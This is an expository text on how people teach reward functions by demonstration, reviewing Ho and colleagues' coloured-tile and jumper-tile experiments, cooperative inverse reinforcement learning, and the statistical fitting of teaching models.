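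The weight κ sets how much reward a teacher will give up to increase the learner's belief in the true reward function. Without discounting, the belief gains along a path add up to the final belief minus the starting belief, so a teacher will give up at most κ times the learner's remaining doubt. At the forks, one recorded choice left the learner 44% sure of the true penalty and two left it 88% sure. The second trip therefore adds 0.44κ in teaching value but has a penalty of 6, so an optimal teacher makes it only if κ is above about 13.6. In their simulations of the coloured-tile task, Ho and colleagues set κ at 10. The observer there begins with eight equally likely reward functions, so bringing it to complete certainty is worth 10 × 7/8, or 8.75 points. That is enough to outweigh the penalty for stepping on four dangerous tiles but not five.

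Losing reward in this way also keeps the teacher from looping indefinitely. In the earlier example, the odds on the true goal tripled each time the teacher took the telling step, so the observer's belief rises from 50% to 75%, then to 90%, 96.4% and 98.8%. At κ = 10, the first repetition is worth 1.5 points, the second 0.64 and the third 0.24. If going back to repeat the step loses the teacher 1 point, the teacher repeats it once and moves on. Discounting can have the same effect without a penalty on steps, because it makes the reward at the goal worth less the later it arrives.

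Discounting also changes the value of the lesson, because early gains in the observer's belief count for more than late ones. On the small grid with goals X and Y, an observer who saw the traveller go left was 98% sure of X after one step. An observer who saw the traveller go up was still at 50% after one step and reached 94% only at the end. With κ = 10 and γ = 0.9, the belief gains are worth 4.8 on the left route and about 4.0 on the upward one, so this teacher, unlike the 2016 one, is rewarded for making the goal clear sooner.

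Including the observer's beliefs in the state also lets the teacher act differently on separate visits to the same tile. A policy that depends only on the tile would have to use the same action probabilities every time. A belief-directed teacher can step onto a safe colour while the observer is unsure about it, return, and then head for the goal because the observer is no longer unsure. The model can also handle actions with random outcomes, where a teacher can't choose a complete path in advance. Ho and colleagues found that, when people were showing the task, this model described their behaviour better than a model of doing it.

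### What the teacher has to know about the learner

Both accounts assume that the teacher knows a great deal. In the cooperative game, the best pair of policies is the one the human and robot would choose if they could coordinate perfectly before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both players this way is clearly infeasible in reality. Their rule for instructive demonstrations requires less agreement, but the human must still know which features the robot uses and what feature counts it expects.

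The belief-directed teacher knows what the observer believed at the start, how error-prone the observer expects a doer to be, and that the observer will update exactly by Bayes' rule. The teacher can therefore predict the observer's belief after any step. Ho and colleagues note this limitation, since real teachers are usually unsure what a learner has understood. A teacher who suspects that the learner looked away has a good reason to repeat a step, but the model does not account for this.

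The accounts differ more in what the teacher has to know about the learner's future. In the cooperative game, the value of a lesson depends on what the robot will do with it. If the robot could make only 40 of each item instead of 50, 90 of one kind would always be better, and the human would have no reason to give up even 0.02. A belief-directed teacher doesn't need to know what the learner will do, because κ rewards true beliefs whether or not anyone uses them. This is convenient for teaching a fact that may be useful in many later tasks, but κ must be chosen or estimated from behaviour, whereas the cooperative game derives the worth of information from its consequences.

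The two objectives can even lead the teacher to choose different actions. Suppose θ can only be a multiple of 0.01 from 0 to 1, and the robot assumes the human is a perfect expert. If the true value is 0.49, making two staples raises the robot's belief in 0.49 from about 1% to 2%, because 50 values remain possible. Making one of each convinces the robot that θ is 0.5 and reduces its belief in 0.49 to zero. A belief-directed teacher would make two staples for any κ above zero, and the robot would then make the less valuable batch. In the cooperative game the human makes one of each, and the robot makes the more valuable batch even though its estimate of θ is slightly wrong.

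This conflict arises because the robot assumes the teacher makes no mistakes. A Boltzmann learner would take one of each as a sign that θ is near 0.5, and would also raise its belief in 0.49. But the example shows that making the observer's belief more accurate and getting a better result from the observer are different aims, and a teacher who gives up reward to teach may need to choose between them.

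### The cost of planning over beliefs

Adding beliefs to the state makes planning much harder. With eight reward functions, rounding each probability to the nearest tenth still leaves 19,448 possible beliefs for every tile on the grid. Ho and colleagues solved their 2018 model using a rounded set of beliefs like this. In *Communication in Action*, they kept only beliefs that simulated or real demonstrators were likely to produce, and replaced any other belief with the nearest one they had kept. They present the model as a description of the problem people solve when they demonstrate, and leave open how people solve it.

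Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that their cooperative game is easier to solve than general problems in which several players share a reward but hold different information. Those problems are NEXP-complete, and the known exact methods for that class can take doubly exponential time. In the cooperative game, θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't, so the game reduces to a single planner's problem in which the robot's belief summarises everything that matters about the past. But at each step the planner has to choose a rule that gives the human an action for every possible θ. With 3 human actions and 6 values of θ, there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules, and each additional value of θ triples the number.

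Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this part of the computation. A plan for the robot already specifies how the robot would respond to each human action, so the planner can work out the human's best action for each θ and ignore all the other rules. They tested the method on a cooking game in which the robot isn't told which recipe the human wants. With three recipes, the older exact method took over six minutes and theirs took 0.11 seconds. With four, the older method ran out of memory, while theirs solved a game with six in 0.31 seconds. Their method also works for a human who sometimes makes mistakes, as long as the human's choices depend on how the robot will respond.

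In one solution to this game, the human may give up a turn of preparation to signal a goal. The human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and every ingredient of the sandwich also goes into the soup. A human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, while one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn, since preparing bread or meat could suggest soup. The idle turn is informative only because this robot expects the human to teach.

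These methods still have to plan over beliefs, which remains impractical for large problems. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a Minecraft building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where earlier studies had used fewer than 20. To do this, they fixed a model of the human in advance and trained the assistant to respond to it. The modelled human's actions depend on the goal and the state of the building, but not on what the assistant believes. The approach therefore scales up the assistant's side of the problem but leaves out the human's planning about how to teach.

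*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated assistance games in which the human's actions both earn reward and signal a preference that may change each round. It gives efficient algorithms that, over many rounds, earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. This is a worst-case result, and particular games can be much easier.

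In some of the easy games, the teacher gives up nothing. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a class of games with "zero-cost pedagogy", where the human can signal any goal with an action that is also best for the task. In their block-building example, a human and a robot each have one block left to place. One goal needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. A human with the second goal could correctly place either block first, so placing the top one first reveals the goal without hurting the task. Lazarski and Fisac proved that in this class a single round of reasoning is enough. The human works out how a literal robot would respond, the robot works out what such a human would do, and neither can improve on the result. Computing this solution takes about as much work as planning when the robot already knows the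 goal. They tested this in simulation, without human participants. The paperclip game is outside the class, because at θ = 0.49 the human has to accept a less valuable pair of items to tell the robot what to make.

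## Which features people emphasise when they show

Ho and colleagues used their three-goal experiment to study how people point out a destination. To study how people teach the features behind a reward, they gave a second group of participants a grid whose tiles were safe or unsafe depending on their colour.

### The coloured-tile task

Participants moved a blue circle up, down, left or right, one tile at a time. White tiles were always safe and worth 0 points. Entering a yellow tile ended the round and earned 10 points, 5 for reaching the goal and 5 for finishing. The remaining tiles were orange, purple or cyan. In each round, each of these colours was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points). The colours' values were independent, so there were 2³ = 8 possible reward functions.

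Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded two with missing data, which left 29 in each group. Everyone trained on eight pairs of rounds, one pair for each reward function. In the first round of each pair, they learned which colours were dangerous by losing points. In the second, they had to apply this on a new grid without feedback.

Participants then played one round with each reward function, knowing which colours were safe. Both groups won and lost points as before, at 2 cents a point, so stepping on a dangerous tile lost them 4 cents. The Do group had no other task. According to the fuller account in *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues told the Show group that another person would watch their moves without seeing their points and then play on a different grid. The partner's points would be added to the demonstrator's bonus. (When the researchers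 paid the bonuses, they assumed that every partner had played as well as possible.)

Showing is worthwhile because the partner plays on a different grid. If the partner played on the same grid, the best demonstration would be an efficient path to copy. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) illustrates that case with robots that replay a recorded movement. Smooth, consistent demonstrations worked best, while those with a lot of hesitation or repeated reorientation were less likely to replay successfully. A detour that helps one learner infer a reward function could therefore make the demonstration less useful to a learner that copies it.

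### What the Show group did differently

People in the Do group took efficient routes, while people in the Show group took routes through several safe colours, stayed on safe colours when white tiles were available, and went back and forth where two safe colours met. Ho and colleagues found that all three differences were statistically significant (p < .01).

| Measure | Show | Do |
|---|---|---|
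| Spread of visits across the three colours (entropy) | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, counted after the first one | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Number of revisited tiles | 1.38 | 0.10 |

Entropy is zero when a person visits coloured tiles of only one colour, and highest when the visits are divided evenly among the three colours. Only four of the eight reward functions have at least two safe colours. In the other four rounds, nobody could mix colours without losing points, so the averages probably understate how much the Show group mixed colours when it was safe to do so.

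The difference in time spent on coloured tiles is small. Two reviewers of the draft by Ho and colleagues noticed that the text contradicted the numbers, which were 0.82 for Show and 0.87 for Do. The published paper gives the higher number to Show, and Ho and colleagues' later analysis in *Communication in Action* found a difference in the same direction. That analysis used mixed-effects regressions, which allow for differences between people and between reward functions. Showing raised entropy by 0.16 and multiplied the odds that a visited tile was coloured by about 13 (p < .0001).

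That effect is far larger than the difference between 0.87 and 0.82, which is an odds ratio of only about 1.5. One likely reason is that the 2016 measure starts at the first coloured tile, so it leaves out anyone who stayed on white throughout. The regression also estimates the effect for an individual rather than the group average, which gives a larger figure when people differ a lot.

The two papers and the 2018 follow-up all analyse the same 464 demonstrations, eight from each of 58 people, so they are not independent replications. The two papers' agreement is evidence that the result doesn't depend on one statistical method, but not that a new group of people would behave the same way.

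The Show and Do groups differed most clearly in looping, since the Do group hardly ever returned to a tile. The 2016 paper reports t = 2.82, but its averages and standard errors give about 5.8. Both values are significant at the reported level. The Show group's standard error implies a standard deviation of about 1.2, nearly as large as the average, so people in that group varied widely in how much they looped. Some paths had more than 25 steps. Ho and colleagues reproduce one from a round in which only orange was dangerous. In it, the demonstrator repeated particular steps in a particular order.

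People who are showing do not seem to simply behave more randomly, a possibility that one reviewer of the 2016 draft raised. Random wandering would have taken them onto dangerous tiles, but the Show group won about as many points as the Do group, so its extra steps must have been mostly on safe tiles. The model fits also count against randomness.

### What an observer learns from each behaviour

Suppose a literal learner thinks orange is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The demonstrator can reach the goal by two equally long routes, one that crosses an orange tile and one that crosses only white tiles. If orange is safe, a doer takes each route half the time. If orange is dangerous, the orange route loses 2 points, and a Boltzmann doer with a temperature of 1 takes it only 12% of the time.

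The table shows the learner's belief after one such choice, for an error-prone doer (temperature 1) and a careful one (temperature 0.1). In the last row, the white route is two steps longer, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the 10-point goal is worth about 0.2 points less.

| The demonstrator takes | Belief at temperature 1 | Belief at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The orange route, equally long | 81% safe | nearly 100% safe |
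| The white route, equally long | 64% dangerous | 67% dangerous |
| The white route, two steps longer | 66% dangerous | 89% dangerous |

A single visit is thus good evidence that a colour is safe, provided that the demonstrator could have avoided it. If the only way forward crosses orange, a doer will take it whether or not orange is safe, so the learner finds out nothing about orange. This is why it helps to stay on a safe colour when white tiles are available. A demonstrator should also visit every safe colour, because an efficient path over orange doesn't show the learner whether cyan is safe.

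Looping adds much information only if the learner allows for mistakes in the demonstration. At a temperature of 1, a second visit to orange raises the learner's belief that it is safe from 81% to 95%. At 0.1, the learner expects fewer mistakes and is already nearly certain after the first visit. People who loop may therefore expect their partner to suspect that a single visit was a mistake.

People can also take repetition as a sign that a movement is meant for them. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) predicted in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* that people would see a movement as communicative if it was repetitive and unlikely to serve any goal in the world. Their experiments supported this in both market-integrated and non-market-integrated communities. Stepping on and off an orange tile fits that description well, so a human partner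 might interpret looping as teaching, which a literal learner can't do.

Danger is harder to teach than safety because the partner can't see the points, so stepping on a dangerous tile would make it look safe. The demonstrator can only avoid the colour, and avoiding it once is weak evidence, because someone who knows that orange is safe will still take an equally long white route half the time. At a temperature of 1, the learner needs to see three such choices to be 85% sure that orange is dangerous, while one visit makes it 81% sure that orange is safe. The demonstrator can strengthen the evidence by passing many orange tiles without entering any, or by taking a longer route around them. A detour is especially informative to a learner that expects careful choices, since a careful doer would rarely take a longer route to avoid a safe tile.

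### Taking risks to show how something works

On the coloured tiles, people could add steps to their demonstrations without losing points. In another experiment in *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues deducted points for every step. They put 41 people in the Show group and 39 in the Do group. Players lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile, and earned 50 for reaching the goal. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player over the next tile. The jumpers were strong in some rounds, working three times in four, and weak in others, working one time in four. Demonstrators in the Show group won 50 points if a partner correctly judged whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and lost 50 if the partner was wrong.

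The Show group made about 0.7 more jumps per round than the Do group, and the odds that a given jump risked landing on a red tile were about 2.7 times as high (p < .0001 for both). Repeated jumps show the partner how often the tiles work. A risky jump is informative even when it fails, because the partner can reason that nobody would try to clear a red tile with a jumper they knew to be weak.

With a strong jumper, trying to clear a red tile loses 2.5 points on average. The partner's answer makes a difference of 100 points, so the attempt breaks even if it makes a correct answer just 2.5 percentage points more likely. People were willing to risk points to inform their partner, but the stakes favoured doing so. This experiment had its own demonstrators, so it is separate evidence that people change their behaviour when showing. However, they were teaching how a tile works, not how much reward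 it carries.

### Exaggerated movement

Both grid tasks are much simpler than most things a person would want to teach a robot. The coloured tiles had three features, each with two possible values, and the demonstrators knew all of them exactly. The participants were online workers who believed they were teaching another person, and they might have taught a machine differently. They could choose only where to go and how often, whereas someone demonstrating with their hands can also change the speed and size of a movement.

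When mothers demonstrate new objects to infants, they stand closer, make larger and simpler movements, and repeat them more. Brand, Baldwin and Ashburn described this pattern in 2002, and the review *Motherese in Interaction* summarises it. Signers also use simpler, slower and more repetitive signs with their infants, according to *InCHORRRuS*.

Of these habits, only repetition could also show up in the grid, and with infants it may have a different purpose. *How infant‐directed actions enhance infants’ attention, learning, and exploration* cites experiments in which infants preferred watching actions performed for infants to watching actions performed for adults. Infants must be looking to learn from a demonstration, whereas the observer in the showing model always sees every step. Exaggeration may help a machine in the same way. *Moving higher and higher* describes work by Nagai and Rohlfing,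 who used a model of visual attention that responds to colour, brightness and motion. They found that exaggerated movements could help a robot identify what to imitate, even without any information about the task or its goal.

A demonstrator can exaggerate without reasoning about what an observer believes. *Free-Ranging Macaque Mothers Exaggerate Tool-Using Behavior when Observed by Offspring* describes monkeys that floss their teeth with hair. When their infants were nearby, mothers paused more often and repeated the action more, but spent about as long with the tool overall. It is hard to know whether they were trying to teach. The tile experiment is clearer because only the Show group was asked to inform someone, so the instructions must have caused the difference in looping.

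### Bending away from the wrong goal

In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) give a mathematical account of one kind of exaggeration. They call motion legible if an observer can infer its goal quickly and confidently. They compare legible motion to the neat handwriting people use when writing for others, which is more careful than their writing in a diary.

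Their observer expects efficient movement and judges each possible goal by how well it explains the path so far. If the observer considers only the best way to continue, the extra cost that a path implies for goal G is

extra(G) = C(path so far) + C(best way on to G) − C(best way from the start to G),

where C is the cost of a path, such as its length. The probability of each goal falls exponentially as its extra cost rises.

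Suppose a robot hand is reaching for a green object 10 cm away, and a red object is also 10 cm away in a slightly different direction. If the hand moves 4 cm straight towards green, it is then 6 cm from green and 6.5 cm from red. This adds nothing to the direct distance to green and 0.5 cm to the direct distance to red, so an observer who began undecided is 62% sure the goal is green. If the hand instead curves away from red, after 4.2 cm it is 6.1 cm from green and 7.3 cm from red. The extra distances are now 0.3 cm and 1.5 cm, and the observer is 77% sure. The curve makes the movement slightly less efficient for reaching green but much less efficient for reaching red.

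A detour around a dangerous colour works the same way, because it would make little sense if the colour were safe. But the robot is pointing out a destination, and its observer doesn't have to learn anything that applies elsewhere. The experiments also concern how people interpret exaggeration, not how they produce it when teaching.

### Emphasising a feature with a robot arm

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) measured what happens to each feature when people try to emphasise one of them. Twelve participants gave 216 demonstrations by guiding a robot arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. They knew that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. In one condition, they received only a general request for a demonstration. In another, they first watched the robot's own attempt. In a third, the request named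 a feature that the robot was uncertain about, either its distance from a person or its distance from a laptop.

Most participants said they emphasised the feature when the request named it, but the average distance hardly changed. On a scale where higher numbers mean farther away, the average distance from the person was 0.418 when the request named that feature and 0.412 when the request was general. The average distances from the laptop were 0.380 and 0.378, respectively.

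Participants disagreed about what to show, which the averages don't reflect. Some kept the arm as far from the laptop as they could. Others brought it closer than before because they thought they were being asked to demonstrate a safe working distance. The standard deviation between participants rose from 0.062 to 0.137 for the laptop, and from 0.022 to 0.099 for the person. With only 12 people these figures are imprecise, but they suggest a difficulty that the coloured tiles avoided. Passing near a laptop could mean "this is close enough" or "distance doesn't matter", whereas stepping on a safe tile can only suggest that the tile is safe.

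Participants also became less consistent about the features that the request didn't mention. For example, when it named the distance from the person, the spread in distance from the laptop was 3.4 times as large as after a general request. A person guiding an arm has to control every feature in the same movement, so concentrating on one can mean neglecting the others, whereas someone on the tile grid can visit orange tiles and then cyan ones. All of these participants were trying to teach, so the study can't be used to compare showing a task with simply doing it.

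Teachers can also emphasise a feature without changing how they move. With *CIVIL* (2025), a system for teaching robots from camera images, they place physical markers to show which positions matter, and they name the relevant objects in words.

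## How well the models predict what teachers do

People behaved differently when showing than when doing, mostly in the directions the showing model predicts. This is a weak test of the model, because many other models would also predict more visits to safe colours. A stricter test compares the probabilities that different models assign to each step a person took.

### Scoring a model against a path

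As in IRL, the probability a model gives to a person's path is the product of the probabilities it gives to each action in the path. This product is called the likelihood, and researchers compare models by its logarithm. A single action with a predicted probability near zero can lower the score drastically.

Researchers fit parameters such as the temperature by trying many values and keeping the ones with the highest likelihood. Suppose a traveller passes the fork 20 times and takes the light road 15 times. The Boltzmann model fits best at a temperature of 1.82, where the light road has a probability of 0.75. The log-likelihood is then 15 ln 0.75 + 5 ln 0.25, or −11.2. A model in which the traveller flips a coin gives the same 20 choices a log-likelihood of 20 ln 0.5, or −13.9.

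Coin-flipping is the Boltzmann model with an infinite temperature. When one model is a special case of another, the two are nested, and the richer one can never fit worse, even if the simpler one is true. The likelihood-ratio test allows for this. Its statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood, which is 5.2 here. If the simpler model is true, the statistic averages about 1 for each extra parameter, and with one extra parameter it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The 15 trips out of 20 are therefore enough to reject coin-flipping. To test a whole group, researchers add up everyone's statistics and extra parameters, and write the result as χ² with the total number of extra parameters in brackets.

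### The 2016 fits

In 2016, Ho and colleagues compared the standard planner (the Boltzmann doer) with the showing model on the coloured-tile paths. They fitted each model separately for each of the eight reward functions in each condition, choosing the parameters that gave the highest median likelihood across people. The planner has one parameter, its temperature. The showing model has four: the temperature the observer expects, the exponent α, the maximum path length and the minimum path probability.

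The fitted maximum path length in the Show condition was between 7 and 11 steps, but some people took more than 25. To score those longer paths, Ho and colleagues converted the model's probabilities for whole paths into probabilities for actions on each tile. The conversion discards the order of visits, which makes the model's predictions worse when people loop.

The planner fitted the Do group better, and the showing model fitted the Show group better. The paper presents the relative fits in a chart and reports no significance test. A likelihood-ratio test wouldn't have been valid, because the planner isn't a special case of this showing model. For the same reason, the showing model's three extra parameters didn't guarantee a better fit.

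Ho and colleagues fitted the planner's temperature, or noise level, to the data. In the Do condition, the best temperature was 0.02 for seven reward functions and 0.04 for the other. In the Show condition, it was 0.02 for four and between 0.08 and 0.30 for the rest. Even at 0.30, the planner is a stronger alternative to the showing model than random wandering would be. With a discount factor of 0.99, it loses about 0.2 points by taking a two-step detour, so it takes the detour about half as often as the direct step. It loses 2 points by entering a dangerous tile, so it takes that step about 800 times less often than an equally direct safe one. It therefore wanders over safe tiles and avoids dangerous ones, much as the Show group did. However, it does not favor safe orange tiles over white ones, whereas the showing model does.

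The method has two weaknesses. A model can have the better median while fitting almost half of the paths very badly, and the fitted values of α are hard to believe as a description of the teachers. In the Show condition, α was 1 for five reward functions and 5, 10 and 20 for the others, although the same 29 people produced all the paths. They are unlikely to have been 20 times as determined to inform their partner about one set of colours as about another. More probably, the data barely constrain α, or α compensates for another error in the model.

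### One set of parameters for each person

The belief-directed model that Ho and colleagues introduced in 2018 contains the planner as a special case, so they could compare the two with a likelihood-ratio test. They fitted the belief-directed model to the same demonstrations and tested each reward function separately. The test rejected the planner for seven of the eight reward functions in the Show condition and for one in the Do condition. That one rejection is weak evidence against the planner, since eight independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false rejection about a third of the time. But the fits were very flexible, because each person's parameters could change from round to round.

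*Communication in Action*, whose final version appeared in 2021, sets a harder test on the same data by using one set of parameters for all eight of a person's paths. Ho and colleagues also added a lapse rate ε, the probability that a person picks an action at random instead of following the Boltzmann formula. The full model has seven parameters: a discount factor, a temperature and a lapse rate for the demonstrator, the same three for the doer the observer imagines, and the weight κ on the observer's belief. They searched a grid of more than ten million combinations.

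The test did not reject the planner for the Do group (χ²(87) = 100.78, p = .15) but did for the Show group (χ²(87) = 391.60, p < 10⁻³⁹). The statistic averaged 3.47 per person in the Do group and 13.50 in the Show group.

The 87 comes from counting three extra parameters for each of 29 people. The paper's supplement counts four, which matches the list of parameters the planner lacks. With four, the Do result is even further from significance (p is about .84), and the Show result is still highly significant. The p-values are approximate either way, because the standard test assumes κ could be negative, which it can't, and because three of the other parameters have no effect when κ is zero. Ho and colleagues also ran a test that avoids these problems. They shuffled the Do and Show labels 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced as large a gap between the groups' means as the real labels did.

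The fitted κ, which measures the strength of the communicative goal, averaged 5.31 in the Show group and 2.55 in the Do group (p < .05). At κ = 5.31, moving the observer from eight equally likely reward functions to certainty is worth about 4.6 points to the demonstrator. The Do group's average isn't good evidence that these people wanted to teach. Because κ can't be negative, errors in the estimates push the average above zero. And if the fitted observer expects nearly random behaviour, κ hardly affects the predictions, so its estimate is close to arbitrary.

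Ho and colleagues found that people with a higher κ tended to have a fitted observer who would learn more from ordinary actions, with a correlation of .50 in the Show group and .27 in the Do group. Only the first correlation is statistically significant, so they interpreted this as evidence that motive and method are linked only in showing. But with 29 people in each group, the two correlations don't differ significantly from each other.

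### Risks that pay only if the observer considers intentions

The jumper-tile experiment (Experiment 2a in *Communication in Action*) tests a more specific part of the theory through the Show group's extra risky jumps. All 80 people played eight grids twice, once with strong jumpers and once with weak ones.

Ho and colleagues simulated three demonstrators for these grids. The first just did the task. The second taught an observer who knows that people choose actions for a reason. The third taught an observer who learns only from what happens after each jump. Both teachers jumped more than the first demonstrator, but only the teacher whose observer considers people's reasons took more risky jumps.

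An invented example shows why. An observer who considers only outcomes will be 75% sure that the jumpers are strong after one successful jump and 25% sure after one failure. Tile colour doesn't affect this inference, so a teacher with this observer should practise over white tiles. A second observer also considers why someone would try to clear a red tile when a detour would lose 4 points. The attempt loses 2.5 points on average if the jumpers are strong and 7.5 if they are weak. At a temperature of 2, a doer would attempt it 68% of the time with strong jumpers and 15% with weak ones, so the attempt alone is good evidence that they are strong. The second observer will be 93% sure of this if the jump works and still 60% sure if it fails.

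The real demonstrators' additional risks match this teacher's, and Ho and colleagues conclude that only the full model predicts how people behaved. They took every setting for these simulations except κ from the tile task, so they did not fit the prediction to people's jumps. This makes the risky jumps better evidence than most of the fits. But a simpler explanation is that someone might jump over a red tile because that is what a jumper is for, without working out what a partner would believe.

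When Ho and colleagues fitted the models to each person, the test rejected the planner for both the Show group (χ²(123) = 1328.24) and the Do group (χ²(117) = 174.27, p < .001). With four extra parameters per person instead of three, the Do result would no longer be significant (p is about .15). If the planner does fail for the Do group, habit may be one reason, since everyone had just played 16 practice grids in which they had to try out the jumpers. The extra parameters can fit such a habit even if nobody is trying to communicate.

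The difference between the groups is much clearer. In this experiment too, no shuffle of the group labels produced a difference as large, and κ was again higher for the Show group (p < .0001). The table's third row gives each group's total divided by its size, and the fourth converts this into the factor by which the belief-directed model raised the probability of a typical path.

| | Tiles, Do | Tiles, Show | Jumpers, Do | Jumpers, Show |
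|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29 | 29 | 39 | 41 |
| Total likelihood-ratio statistic | 100.78 | 391.60 | 174.27 | 1328.24 |
| Mean per person | 3.5 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 32.4 |
| Gain in probability per path | 1.24 times | 2.33 times | 1.15 times | 2.75 times |
| Mean fitted κ | 2.55 | 5.31 | 1.49 | 5.68 |

### Relative fit and absolute accuracy

The likelihood-ratio test measures how much better one model is than another, not how good either is. Suppose someone's eight tile paths contain 80 actions. A statistic of 13.5 then means that the belief-directed model gave each action a probability about 9% higher, on average, than the planner did. The statistic would be the same whether that probability rose from 0.80 to 0.87, where both models predict people well, or from 0.30 to 0.33, where neither does.

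The fitted lapse rates give some idea of absolute accuracy. On the tiles they averaged 0.04 for the Do group and 0.05 for the Show group, and with the jumpers 0.03 and 0.18. So even the model that accounts for teaching fits the jumper teachers best when nearly one in five of their choices is treated as random. These teachers may have been following a method that the model doesn't include.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compared the two models on the tile data person by person. The planner described 89.7% of the Do group better than the belief-directed model did, but the belief-directed model did better for only 70.0% of the Show group. Some of the people told to show may simply have done the task.

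Milli and Dragan then tried a mixture in which the demonstrator follows one model on some steps and the other on the rest. An even split fitted the Show group as a whole best, far better than either model alone. The best split varied widely between individuals, from nearly pure doing to nearly pure showing.

Even a mixture with 1% of one model and 99% of the other fitted much better than a pure model, probably because a pure model gives some actions extremely low probabilities. If one model gives an action a probability of one in a million and the other gives it 0.5, adding 1% of the second raises the probability to about 0.005, which is 5,000 times as high. A few such actions can dominate the score. The models in this comparison had no lapse rate to prevent that, whereas the ones in *Communication in Action* did.

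A more direct check is to generate behaviour from the fitted model and compare it with what people did. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this for teaching by example in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*. They asked 151 people to make ten-bead necklaces, each of which had to teach a learner three short patterns of beads. A model based on the teaching rule of Shafto and colleagues fitted people's necklaces much better than a baseline that chose at random among all necklaces containing the patterns. But people's necklaces were simpler than the ones the fitted model generated, and learners recovered more of the patterns from people's necklaces. Adding a preference for laying out the patterns one after another from the left improved the model's fit, and the combination also fitted better than that preference alone. The teaching rule was therefore useful but incomplete,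 which the comparison with the random baseline could not have shown.

### Predicting new people and new grids

Ho's team measured every model's fit on the same paths used to choose its parameters, so a flexible model could do well by fitting chance patterns in the data. Akaike's information criterion, a standard correction, estimates which model would predict new data better by subtracting 2 from the likelihood-ratio statistic for each extra parameter. After this correction for its four extra parameters, the belief-directed model still has an average advantage of 5.5 in the tile task's Show group and 24.4 in the jumper task's. The planner does better in both Do groups, including the one for which the likelihood-ratio test rejected it. These results support the distinction between doing and showing, but the correction is only an approximation, and it estimates how well the models would predict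 more paths of the same kind from the same people.

Cross-validation tests prediction directly by fitting the models to part of the data and scoring them on the rest. The split has to match the kind of prediction researchers care about. *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, a study of how people choose sources of information, built its splits to favour models that extrapolate to new participants. For the tile task, a comparable test would fit the models to 28 of the 29 people in the Show group and predict the remaining person's paths. That is harder than what Ho's team did, because the new person's κ would be unknown and people differ so much.

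Neither the 2016 paper nor *Communication in Action* reports a test on held-out people or grids. Milli and Dragan's separate analysis doesn't provide one either, because it uses parameters that Ho and colleagues chose in their 2018 paper to produce paths that looked like these same demonstrations.

A robot that learns from a new teacher in a new room has to predict an unfamiliar person in an unfamiliar setting, so the best test would hold out people and grids together. It would also compare the average probability the model gives to the teachers' actions with the results of random choice, which gives 0.25 when four moves are available, and of a prediction based on what other people did on the same grid. Even this test would not show which model a robot should use, because Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict demonstrations better and still lead to worse inferences about the reward.

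The tile experiment should also compare the belief-directed model with a stronger alternative than the planner. People might treat every step onto a safe colour as if it earned a small bonus. They would then visit several safe colours, stay on them and loop without considering anyone's beliefs. The two accounts differ in when the looping should stop. With a fixed bonus, the tenth visit to orange is as attractive as the first, apart from the delay in reaching the goal. In the belief-directed model, each visit is worth less as the observer becomes surer that orange is safe, so a teacher should move on sooner if earlier steps have already made this clear. An experimenter could distinguish the two by varying how much the observer has already seen and counting the repetitions.

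## What learners recover from demonstrations meant to teach

To test whether a teacher's extra steps help someone learn more, Ho and colleagues (2016) trained maximum-likelihood IRL on the coloured-tile paths of the Do and Show groups. The algorithm is a literal learner, so it can't interpret a step as teaching.

### Training a standard algorithm

The teacher in the 2016 showing model expects a learner that chooses among the task's eight reward functions. Maximum-likelihood IRL instead searches over continuous weights, so it could assign −0.7 to orange and −5 to cyan, rather than 0 or −2. The only restriction Ho and colleagues placed on it was to keep every weight except the goal's at or below zero.

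They then measured the distance between the weights the algorithm learned and the true ones. The algorithm got closer to the true weights when it learned from the Show group's paths than from the Do group's. It also learned better from the showing model's two top-ranked paths than from the standard planner's. The paper gives the distances only in a chart, without a significance test, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size.

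A literal learner benefits from demonstrations meant to teach even though it doesn't model why the person chose a route. Suppose all three colours are safe. Someone who is doing the task crosses an orange tile, then avoids a purple one by taking an equally short white route. If purple has a weight of 0, the Boltzmann model gives that white route a probability of 0.5. Lowering the weight to −2 raises the probability to 0.88, so the algorithm lowers it, even though purple is safe. The same tendency correctly penalised puddles in the example by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues. Someone who is showing the task also steps on purple, which raises its weight to the upper limit of zero, the true value.

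That limit probably matters more for showing than for doing. The simplest literal explanation of someone stepping back and forth on orange is that orange earns points. If the algorithm gave orange a weight of 0.2, then with a discount factor of 0.99, pacing on orange forever would be worth 20 points, twice as much as reaching the goal, so a robot with those weights would never finish. The limit rules this out because the learner assumes from the start that colours can only be harmless or harmful. The 2016 result therefore doesn't show that looping is safe for a learner without this knowledge.

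The distance between the learned and true weights is also an imperfect measure of how well the learner would perform. If the learner gives a safe colour a weight of −0.5 instead of 0, the error is small, but the learner will take a two-step detour, losing about 0.2 points, to avoid one harmless tile. Giving a dangerous colour −10 instead of −2 is an error 16 times as large, but the learner will still choose correctly wherever there is a short way round. Ho and colleagues did not report how many points the trained algorithm would score on a new grid.

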